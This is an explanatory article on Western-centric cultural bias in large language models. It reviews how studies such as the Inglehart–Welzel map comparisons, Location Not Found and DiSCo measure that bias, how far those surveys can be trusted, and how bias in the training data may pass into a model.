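# Western-centric bias in large language models: can filtering or deleting training data remove it?

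## What is Western-centric bias, and at what points could it be removed?

Western-centric bias in a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) is a tendency to use Western settings, names, foods or values when the request doesn't call for them, or to handle Western material better than other material. "Western" often means American. Researchers have measured this bias in many models, and one proposed remedy is to filter or delete the training text that supposedly causes it.

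In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin (2026) describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian, advising the friend to put their own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect their boundaries. Barkin writes that Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus and harmony within the family. The friend noticed the mismatch, but Barkin suspects that many users would not.

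This is a single secondhand anecdote, so it doesn't show how common such answers are. But it does show that a model can be fluent in Indonesian and still give an Indonesian user advice that suits American culture, a problem that better translation would not fix.

### Three problems under one name

The word "bias" covers several different problems here, and a model can have one without the others.

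A *cultural default* is the country or culture that a model assumes when the prompt names none. Ask for a short scene of a family dinner and the model has to put something on the table. Some default is unavoidable, since every dinner happens somewhere, and Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, point out that bias in this sense is not automatically a fault: any use of language carries a perspective. The trouble starts when the same perspective turns up for everybody. It can even turn up against a plain cue. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, gave two models an Arabic sentence to complete, about an Arab grandmother and what she always makes for dinner. The suggestions included ravioli and steak alongside kibbeh and kabsa. (The models were GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, an Arabic-specific system, and both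 are now history.)

A *cultural knowledge gap* is lower accuracy or less detail about some cultures than about others. A model that cannot say what kabsa is has this gap, while one that can describe kabsa but still defaults to steak has a problem with its default. Barkin found the second problem with the Indonesian word *malu*, often translated as "shame" but closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. When Barkin asked for a definition, the models mentioned the social side of the word. When a scenario merely used it, they treated *malu* as a private emotion to manage through self-reflection and confidence-building. MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* draws the same distinction in a test of Arab customs. Telling a model which country it is dealing with helps somewhat, which suggests that it has knowledge it does not always use unprompted.

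*Value alignment with a population* is how closely a model's survey answers match those of people in a given country. Researchers usually measure it with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries questions such as how important family is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 4. Values are harder to measure than facts. As *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) notes, different communities may interpret or apply the same value differently, so a model whose survey answers match a country's won't necessarily give the advice that people there would give.

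Social stereotypes are also distinct from cultural bias. A model that links nurses with women, or Arab names with poverty, has learned an unfair association about a group. A model with every such association removed could still set every family dinner it writes about in the United States. Most experiments with deleting data measured stereotypes, so their results apply to cultural bias only by analogy.

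Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make things worse. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to give models the values of ten linguistic and cultural settings by training a small add-on for each on World Values Survey answers. They then asked the adapted models to judge whether texts were offensive. If the survey answers had conveyed distinct outlooks, the Korean add-on should have done best on Korean texts, the Turkish one on Turkish texts, and so on. They found no such pattern in the Llama models they examined most closely. The training also changed the models' scores on a general knowledge exam covering subjects like mathematics and biology. That exam is a poor measure of knowledge of customs, but the changes show that adjusting a model's values can also affect its performance on factual questions.

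Matching a survey can also make a model's answers less diverse, even though people within a country hold different opinions. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) describes this trade-off between agreement with a population and diversity in the answers. Adding facts might not change a model's defaults either. Barkin's models could already define *malu*, so another encyclopedia article about it might not change their advice.

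### How a model is made

The points at which Western-centric bias could be removed depend on how developers build a model. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers published the data and the recipe for every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Deleting data on an enormous scale is already a routine part of making a model. Most of the text for Olmo 3, for example, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which supplied 252.6 billion documents. The team's software removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by topic, scored them for quality, and mixed them with academic papers, computer code, mathematics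 and encyclopedias.

Next, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The final Olmo 3 mix contained about 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl.

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model so as to reduce its error, or loss, which for a text of tokens x₁ to x_T is

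loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

Each term is the penalty for one token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of one in a hundred. The formula does not measure culture, truth or politeness. The model gets a low loss by predicting what its training text usually contains.

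The result of pretraining is a *base model*, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. (The Olmo 3 team added two shorter stages before calling its base model finished: 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", aimed mainly at mathematics, code and question answering, and then practice with long documents.)

Everything after that is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better by people or other models, and makes answers like the better one more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human judgements serve as the reward. Many developers, including the Olmo team, add a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with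 checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

These stages require very different amounts of computing. For the larger Olmo 3 model, building the base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, while post-training took about nine days. Anyone who wants to see the full effect of changing the pretraining text has to build the base model again.

### What happens inside

A model is a stack of *layers*, each of which performs a calculation on numbers and passes the result to the next. The *weights* are the strengths of the connections in those calculations. Training sets the weights, and they then stay fixed unless somebody changes them. The *activations* are the numbers that pass through the layers as the model processes a text, and they change with every input.

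The Arabic word *maqluba* means "flipped", and it is also the name of a rice dish that the cook turns upside down to serve. If we treat the word as a single token for simplicity, the model first turns it into a list of numbers, called a vector, which is the same whether the sentence is about the dish or an overturned car. Each layer then updates the vector using the surrounding words. If those words include "grandmother" and "kitchen", the vector at higher layers can come to reflect food. The vector at a given layer is the model's *representation* of that piece of text. A representation may carry a good deal of information that the text never states, possibly including where the scene is set, so it is one point where bias might be removed.

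### Where a repair can act

A *data-level fix* changes what the model trains on, such as by filtering, deleting, adding, reweighting or labelling text. A *representation-level fix* changes the activations or weights of a trained model without changing its original training data. One simple version adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer every time the model runs, to try to push its output towards, say, an Indonesian setting.

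| Point in the sequence | Data-level fix | Representation-level fix |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and filtering | Delete, add or label documents | No model exists yet |
| Pretraining | Change how often the model sees each source | Not normally: the weights are still forming |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Change the example answers | Possible on the base model beforehand |
| Preference training | Change the comparisons, or who makes them | Possible between rounds |
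| Finished model in use | None without more training | Edit the weights, or shift activations as the model runs |

Some methods are harder to classify. *Unlearning*, for example, is further training meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Although it involves training, it belongs with the representation-level fixes because it changes the finished model and not the original corpus.

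Two papers on gender bias group the methods slightly differently. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) separates methods that act before, during and after training, and *Acmite* (2026) has a category for methods that revise an answer after the model has produced it. Bias can also be reduced through the prompt. *The Culture Within* (2026) finds that naming the user's country there narrows the gap between English-speaking countries and others, but this changes neither the data nor the model, and someone has to remember to do it.

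Each family of methods has a practical weakness. According to *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025), people who curate data cannot foresee every problem before training or adjust the result after release. A shift in activations is easy to undo, but it may apply to every conversation, including those in which the user wanted an American dinner.

### Why deletion appeals, and what it assumes

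The argument for deleting data is that a model learns its expectations from text, so if too much of that text is Western, removing some of it should weaken its Western-centric expectations. Developers would not need to understand the model's internals, and no hidden tendency would remain for a clever prompt to bring out.

People have already changed training data, or proposed changing it, to address other kinds of bias. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch-first training collection, leaves out sources such as Reddit and Common Crawl, partly to try to reduce harmful bias and offensive content. In June 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), Musk proposed using the chatbot Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", deleting errors, and then retraining Grok on the result. Musk's complaint was political, and neither project aimed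 to remove a Western default.

A toy example shows the most that deletion could achieve. Suppose a corpus contains 100 descriptions of family dinners, 95 American and 5 Arab, and a model simply learns the proportions. It will set 95% of its dinners in America. Deleting 90 of the American descriptions would make the two settings equally likely, but the model would still have only five Arab dinners to learn from and would learn no more about kabsa than before. It would also lose whatever else those 90 documents contained. Deleting all 95 would give the model an Arab default rather than make it neutral.

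Even this modest success depends on the bias being in documents that someone can identify. *Bias in the Machine?* restates two conditions that the researcher Hooker sets for any "data fix": knowing in advance which attributes cause the harm, and having complete, reliable labels for them. An abusive forum post comes close to meeting these conditions, because a person or a classifier can recognize the abuse. A recipe blog written for people who own ovens and celebrate Thanksgiving does not, and neither does a sensible column about setting boundaries with your mother. Each is harmless by itself, and the bias comes from there being so many of them and so few of anything else, so a filter that judges documents one at a time cannot detect it.

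Deletion also works only if the remaining data does not carry the same bias. Removing American news sites may leave the same assumptions in novels, product reviews and the word problems in mathematics textbooks. Synthetic data is another possible source. More than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix are labelled "synthetic", which covers a great deal of text that other models wrote or reworked. If those models had a Western default, their output could pass it on even if the training data included no Western websites.

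Finally, later training must not bring the bias back. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many of the preference judgements used in this training come from very small groups, in one case 28 annotators hired by Peking University. Anthropic's 2022 constitution, a written set of principles by which a model judged and revised its own answers, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the OECD and Google's AI Principles. *Reflections* calls these Western liberal-democratic sources, though that description fits Google better than the United Nations, which adopted the Declaration. If the judges prefer Western answers, such as the one about boundaries, training will push the model towards those answers even if the developer has balanced the pretraining text.

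## How is the bias measured, and how strong is it?

To find out whether deleting data removes the bias, researchers have to measure it before and after. Nearly all of the many tests they have built show a lean towards Western or American answers, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the test, and some tests are unreliable. Most of the results below concern cultural defaults or values, two concern political positions, and none concerns social stereotypes.

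### Value surveys

The best-known measurement comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which places OpenAI's models on a map that political scientists use to compare countries. The version published in PNAS Nexus in September 2024 covers five models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024).

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map has two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much importance people place on religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

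A country's position comes from ten questions in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They include how happy people are, how important God is in their lives, whether abortion can be justified and whether they have ever signed a petition. Since the questions use different scales, the first step is to standardise each answer: subtract the average answer and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a number z. A statistical method called principal component analysis then looks for weighted sums of the ten numbers that capture as much as possible of the variation between respondents:

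PC = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

The two best sums, PC₁ and PC₂, give the coordinates after a fixed rescaling:

x (self-expression) = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38

y (secular) = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01

A country's point on the map is the average of its respondents' two sums. Together, the sums capture 39% of the variation in answers to the ten questions, so the map leaves out the other 61%.

To place a model, Tao and colleagues told it "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and then asked, for example, how happy it was on a scale from 1 to 4. They repeated this with ten wordings (such as "typical person" and "world citizen"), put the answers through the same formulas and averaged the results. They measured the model's bias with respect to a country as the straight-line distance between their points.

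GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 3.95 from Ghana and 4.10 from Jordan. Its average distance from the 107 countries and territories was 2.42, compared with 2.39 for GPT-3 and 3.35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the models did not improve steadily over the four years. All five models leaned towards self-expression, while their positions on the religious axis varied more.

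These results are easier to interpret than many others because the prompt specifies an average human being. Finland has fewer than six million people, so the answer should not be Finnish, however one averages humanity.

When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a person born and living in Jordan, the distance between its answers and Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. So GPT-4o could reproduce Jordanian answers quite well but didn't do so by default. Naming the country brought the model closer to 71% of countries and reduced the average distance to 1.57, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

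More recent models show something similar. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, all from 2026, with 40 countries. Its map is scaled differently, so its distances can't be compared with the earlier ones. With no country named, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model whose answers always placed it at the centre would have done better. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24.

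Some of the tilt remained even then. All four models except Gemini placed countries too far towards self-expression. The models placed Iran most accurately, and four of the five worst placements were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, all in East or Southeast Asia, so the errors did not simply grow with distance from the West.

JEV, a model TypeSafe released in September 2026, is unusual in that it only returns a probability for each option in a list and never writes text. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave it a 24-question values survey, sometimes describing the respondent as Saudi or American and sometimes describing nobody. On a scale from JEV's average "American" answers (0) to its average "Saudi" answers (1), its answers with no respondent described scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic, so asking in Arabic did not make the default any more Saudi.

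JEV's default answers were closer to its American answers than to its Saudi ones, but they were not quite American. In English, they were 61.5 points from the American answers and 111.0 from the Saudi ones, and most of the 61.5 points lay in directions unrelated to the difference between the American and Saudi answers. Both sets of answers were also JEV's own imitations of Americans and Saudis. In one of the sixteen combinations of language and set-up, a third-person question in Arabic, the default moved to the midpoint between the two.

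### Questions that leave out the country

People ask chatbots questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the emergency number is, and they may not mention which country they mean. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) used 44 such questions, including the legal drinking age, the end of the tax year and the name of the first president. They translated the questions into 12 languages, collected the correct answers for 49 countries and regions, and tested 32 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1.

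Counting American answers isn't enough, because some of them are also correct elsewhere. The dataset gives 21 as the drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may be perfectly right. The US-bias score therefore subtracts these coincidences:

US bias = P_observed(US answer) − P_expected(US answer)

The first term is the share of questions where the model's reply includes the American answer. The second is the share of correct local answers that match the American one, and it gives equal weight to every country where the language is spoken. Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated the score for each of the 11 non-English languages and averaged the results.

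On average, 26% of answers should have matched the American one, but 50% of replies included it, which gives a bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, to 0.42 for Grok 4.

The 50% figure makes the bias sound worse than it is, because it includes responses that gave the local answer and added the American one. A model asked in Korean for the international phone code gave Korea's, then added those of the United States and Japan. Additions like this made up 17.5% of all responses. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model asked in French when "the constitution" was signed gave the date of the US Constitution. In another 8.7%, the answer was right for the United States and some countries where the language is spoken, but not others. For example, a model asked in Spanish for the emergency number might answer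 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain.

This also affects comparisons between models. Models trained to follow instructions tend to list more possible answers than base models do, and Mor-Lan and colleagues found that the increase in listing was closely correlated with the increase in US bias (0.95). A high score can therefore mean either that a model lists many possible answers and always includes the US, or that it leaves out other countries.

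A separate regional-bias score compares countries that share a language. For a country c,

regional bias(c) = P_observed(c) / P_expected(c)

where the top is the country's share of the matches in the model's answers and the bottom is its share in the dataset. A score of 1 is neutral. If Honduras accounts for 4% of the Spanish answers in the dataset but only 2% of the matches in the model's replies, it scores 0.5.

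In French, the models overrepresented France and underrepresented Haiti, Congo and Mali. In Spanish, they favoured Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, which has many Spanish speakers, over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A country's score tends to rise with the logarithm of its speaker population, by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase. This logarithmic relationship explains 41% of the variation between countries, while a linear one explains 14%. Among English-speaking countries, the models underrepresented Australia and New Zealand as well as South Africa, so "Western" bias doesn't always favour Western countries.

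The US bias also varied by topic. It was between 0.23 and 0.30 for questions about government, infrastructure and language, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture. Results from a test built on facts such as phone codes and tax years may therefore not apply well to customs such as family dinners.

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question came with four answers, all of them normal in one of 12 cultures and none of them wrong. The models, released between late 2024 and early 2026, were GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and four with downloadable weights (Gemma 3n, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2). When the models had no hint about the user, British answers made up 18.2% of their choices and American answers 17.0%, after correcting for how often each culture appeared as an option. Ethiopian and northern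 Nigerian answers made up 3.0% each. Equal shares would be 8.3%.

Here too, the bias favors only some Western countries. Spain (9.1%) and Greece (7.1%) each got close to an equal share, which was less than China or South Korea got.

Telling the models where the user lived helped, but they still picked that culture's answer only 43% to 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding that the user wanted something familiar and locally appropriate raised this to between 50% and 66%. These instructions helped users from well-documented cultures (the UK, US, China and South Korea) more than users from less-documented ones (Ethiopia, northern Nigeria and Assam), widening the gap between the two groups in all six models. Arora and colleagues blame unbalanced training data for the pattern the models share, but they did not examine any training data.

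### Does the language of the prompt matter?

*Location Not Found* bases its US-bias score entirely on questions in languages other than English. This counts against the idea that the bias comes only from English text, since one might then expect it to fade when people use other languages. The language of a prompt still changes what models write, and in some respects it matters more than the choice of model.

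*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measures political neutrality, which is different from a cultural default. It covers 11 models in use in early 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large. For each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages, every model wrote ten passages in favour of something (environmental policies, say), ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A simple classifier learned to tell the favourable passages from the opposing ones, then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them. If a model's neutral passages fall closer to its own favourable passages in Thai than they do in English, its neutral point differs between the two languages.

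Of the systematic variation in these neutral points, 62% involved the language, 26% the topic and 12% the model. The pattern across languages was similar from one model to another. The average of any ten models predicted the eleventh fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61.

But the systematic part is only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% comes from differences between passages written in the same language, by the same model, on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Language therefore accounts for roughly 7% of the total variation, and the model for between 1% and 2%. Some of the language effect may also come from the translators' word choices, since swapping one English-style synonym for another within a language (such as "about" for "regarding") moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language.

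Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic, with no fixed lean for each language across topics, so the five-to-one ratio doesn't show that models adopt the culture of whichever language they are using. Amayuelas and colleagues also checked whether the pattern followed differences in cultural values between societies, and found no match beyond chance.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found a clearer geographical pattern on a much narrower subject, the war in Ukraine. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all in use in September 2026, rated twenty statements about the war in each of 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Public opinion of Russia tended to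 be more favourable in countries where the models' answers in the country's language leaned more towards Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). The statements again concern politics rather than culture, but the results show that models of this generation still answer differently depending on the language.

*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared how models from 2024 and 2025 responded to English and Chinese prompts about food, festivals, etiquette and other customs. Chinese prompts moved the answers towards East Asia, with dishes such as hotpot replacing roast chicken. That suits a user in Chengdu, but it doesn't help a Kenyan writing in either language, or an Indian or Nigerian who writes in English because they work in it.

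### How far can the surveys be trusted?

It is doubtful that language models have the fairly stable opinions that surveys assume. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or early 2025. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often changed the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between real countries.

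Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving people in one country and people in another, its answers did rank the countries. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that option every time, so the apparent prejudice had depended on the option being missing.

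In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (August 2026), Nguyen and Ahmad applied this kind of objection to the cultural map itself. They repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure on 12 models. Eleven dated from 2023 or 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Yi-6B and the Arabic-adapted AceGPT), and the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out in 2026.

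They asked each question repeatedly with different random seeds, and again with 30 versions of the instructions that varied in wording and tone. For each model and question, they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is how much the answer varies by chance alone, σ_prompt is how much it varies with the instructions, and σ_culture is how much the average answer varies between models. When the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than the differences between models. This happened in 49 of the 117 cases where the ratio could be calculated, or 42%. Being large didn't prevent this, since GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six out of ten questions.

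Changing only the tone of the instructions could move a model far across the map. Switching from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units, although one of the Qwen models barely moved. Some models also refused to answer. Llama 3.1 would not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and it can't be placed on the map without those answers.

Even so, the models' placement was again Western. All ten models that could be placed were on the self-expression side, and their average was close to the position Tao and colleagues had reported.

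Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains the Western placement. If it did, they argue, models made for other populations should land closer to those populations. The three Qwen2.5 models come from China and had a great deal of Chinese text in their training data, yet all three landed on the self-expression side, between 1.81 and 3.38. AceGPT had extra training on Arabic text, but it could not be placed because it refused the question about national pride. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted a middling answer, purely as an illustration, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They conclude that the Western placement may have less to do with the data than with asking only ten questions, in English, and reducing the answers to two axes.

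This is a serious objection, but it proves less about the training data than it might seem to. AceGPT's developers started from Llama 2, which Meta had trained mostly on English, and added Arabic text. Chinese developers also use plenty of English text, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its training data. All the questions were in English too, which may well bring out whatever a bilingual model learned from English. These models differ in almost everything, so a fair test would need others that differ only in their training data.

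"Western" also doesn't describe the Qwen results well. The two smaller models scored 3.77 and 3.96 on the secular axis, too high to fit on Nguyen and Ahmad's chart. East Asian countries tend to be secular on this map, so these models could have moved in an East Asian direction and overshot. But it is at least as plausible that small models give odd answers, since Google's small Gemma 2 also scored high (2.11).

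Other studies do find differences by origin. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models put individual values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favour harmony. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports distinct cultural outlooks in ChatGPT and China's ErnieBot. Both results are evidence that a model's origin has an effect, but neither shows whether the difference comes from pretraining text or from later training.

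The noise-to-signal ratio also has a weakness, because its denominator measures how much the models differ from one another, not how much they differ from Jordan or Ghana. If twelve models all gave Finnish answers with a little random variation, the differences between them would be tiny and the ratio would be very high, even though every model's answers were plainly Finnish. A high ratio is therefore a reason not to rank the models, but it isn't evidence that their shared position is an accident.

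So the general direction of the lean holds up, but the exact coordinates don't. The models in the repeat study ranged from 0.88 to 6.05 on the self-expression axis, a wider gap than the one between GPT-4o and Jordan in the original. The self-expression side is also only loosely Western, since it includes Uruguay. The lean is credible because it also appears in tests that don't measure opinions. The questions about phone codes and drinking ages in *Location Not Found* have correct answers, but the models still drifted towards the American ones in languages other than English.

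Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance by 0.85 units, and a change of tone can move a model by more than twice that. If a retrained model moves half a unit towards Ghana under a single set of instructions, the shift could easily be noise. Anyone testing whether deleting data works would therefore have to use many wordings before and after retraining, and preferably a second kind of test.

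### What would an unbiased model answer?

All of these scores compare a model with some ideal, and researchers don't agree on the ideal. Arora and colleagues choose equal shares, so each of the 12 cultures should get one twelfth. Shares could arguably follow population instead, so that a person in China counts as much as a person in Greece. The table applies both standards to the same choices by their six models. The population column is a rough calculation from the current populations of the 12 places.

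| Culture | Equal shares | Shares by population | What the models chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.3% | about 3% | 18.2% |
| United States | 8.3% | about 13% | 17.0% |
| China | 8.3% | about 55% | 9.8% |
| Greece | 8.3% | under 1% | 7.1% |
| Ethiopia | 8.3% | about 5% | 3.0% |

Britain is overrepresented and Ethiopia underrepresented by either standard, but the results for the other three countries depend on which one is used. The United States has twice its equal share but is not far above its share by population. Greece is slightly below its equal share and far above its share by population, while China is slightly above the first and far below the second. The regional scores in *Location Not Found* also depend on this choice, because they treat equal shares for every country as neutral. By that standard, a model that mentions Mexico more often than Honduras is biased, even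 though it might be mentioning Mexico too rarely for its population.

Neither standard depends on who is asking. A model that picked answers at random would be unbiased under equal shares, but with four options it would give an Ethiopian user the Ethiopian one only a quarter of the time. For most practical purposes, the user's own culture seems the better target. Someone who needs an ambulance, for example, needs the local emergency number. But this target requires the model to know or ask where the user is, and it risks stereotyping people who may not want the typical local answer. It also doesn't help when someone asks for a short story and has given no clue about themselves.

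Another view is that an answer should favour no culture, either by staying general or by mentioning several. For such answers, Tan, Jiang and colleagues include a "no bias" verdict, which most surveys lack. It is hard to decide when an answer deserves that verdict. They had eight models judge the same English answers from GPT-4o, and the share judged free of bias ranged from 10% (Llama 70B) to 99% (GLM-4).

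The choice of target also affects what deletion could achieve. Removing American text might bring the overall shares closer to equality, or to the distribution of the world's population. It would not teach a model to give an Ethiopian user an Ethiopian answer and a Greek user a Greek one, because a model with perfectly balanced defaults could still fail to adapt to the user.

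## How does the bias get from the training data into the model?

Deleting Western text can remove the bias only if Western text causes it. The usual explanation is that most training text is about a few countries, so a model that learns to predict text learns to write about those countries. The evidence supports much of this explanation, but some failures that look like a preference for the West come from ambiguities in Arabic, and deleting Western text would not fix them.

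### Learning from counts

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word really comes next. For a context c and a next word w, the ideal is

p(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

Suppose "for dinner we had" appears 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "lasagna" 40 times and "kabsa" twice. The best prediction is then 4% for lasagna and 0.2% for kabsa, even if nobody who wrote those sentences had anything against kabsa. (A real model doesn't store a table of counts, and it also learns from similar phrases, so its probabilities only approximate these.)

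This could produce both a cultural default and a gap in cultural knowledge. But when the prompt names Ghana, the amount of American text should matter less than the number of Ghanaian dinners described in the corpus.

Training data mentions some countries far more often than others. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted country names in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. That is about three mentions per inhabitant for France, but only about one for every three inhabitants for Brazil and China. China therefore gets few mentions for its population, even though its name appears twice as often as France's.

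A non-Western country can be better documented than a Western one. If what matters is how often a country appears in the training data, models should know China well, and they seem to. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that models including GPT-4 often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they did worse in languages such as Chinese and Hindi.

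Spelling reflects varieties of English rather than cultural defaults, but it is much easier to count, so its frequency in training data can be compared with a model's output. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up between 73% and 87% of the matches in six pretraining corpora. The researchers then gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens. On average, every model gave the British version a lower probability.

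They also asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for short answers in English. A classifier labelled 66% to 79% of each model's answers American, compared with 72% to 80% of the text in the six corpora. These similar ranges suggest that models roughly reproduce the proportions in web text, although most of the developers keep their training data secret, and public post-training datasets also lean American. Asking for British English lowered GPT-4o's share of American answers to encyclopedic questions from 79% to 45%.

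### Tracing a dish back to its documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a method called MEMOED to find out why a model names a particular dish when writing about a particular person, which counting mentions of a country doesn't show. They used OLMo-7B, an early model in the same family, because its pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable.

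The researchers had the model continue short texts such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". A similar prompt asked what the neighbour was wearing. They collected 300 continuations per topic for each of 110 cultures, and another model picked out 2,370 different foods and 1,002 garments. MEMOED then tested whether the model had memorised each item's link to the culture from the corpus.

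The test starts with single documents. For each document that mentions both the item and the culture, it calculates

signal = log₂(mentions of this culture / mentions of all other cultures)

If the signal is zero or more, the culture gets at least as many mentions as all the others combined. The document then counts as evidence if the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text OLMo-7B can process at once. If the signal is between −1 and 0, the culture gets at least half as many mentions as the others combined, and the document counts only if the culture and the item are within two sentences of each other. This excludes a list of world cuisines that happens to mention both India and sushi.

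The next step is a contribution score:

contribution = documents that count as evidence / all documents that mention the item

Suppose 10,000 documents mention biryani, and 3,000 of them count as evidence for India but only 300 for Pakistan. India scores 0.30 and Pakistan 0.03. MEMOED compares these scores across all the cultures for which the model produced biryani, and classes the item as memorised for any culture whose score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. In the real data, India reached this threshold for biryani, while no culture reached it for roast turkey.

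Li and colleagues checked the results with 257 people born in eight of the countries, who said whether each item was typical of their culture. MEMOED's agreement with their answers was 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food, where 1 is perfect agreement.

An item that the model produced for only six or seven cultures can't reach the threshold of 2.6 standard deviations above the average for any of them, because among n cultures the maximum is √(n − 1). (For five or fewer, the method takes the culture with the highest score, if that score is above a minimum.) An item that belongs equally to two cultures can't pass unless the model produced it for at least 16. MEMOED therefore probably undercounts dishes that neighbouring countries share, such as those of the Arab world.

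Even so, the results broadly fit the frequency account. The model tended to have memorised more items for cultures mentioned in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. It had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45.

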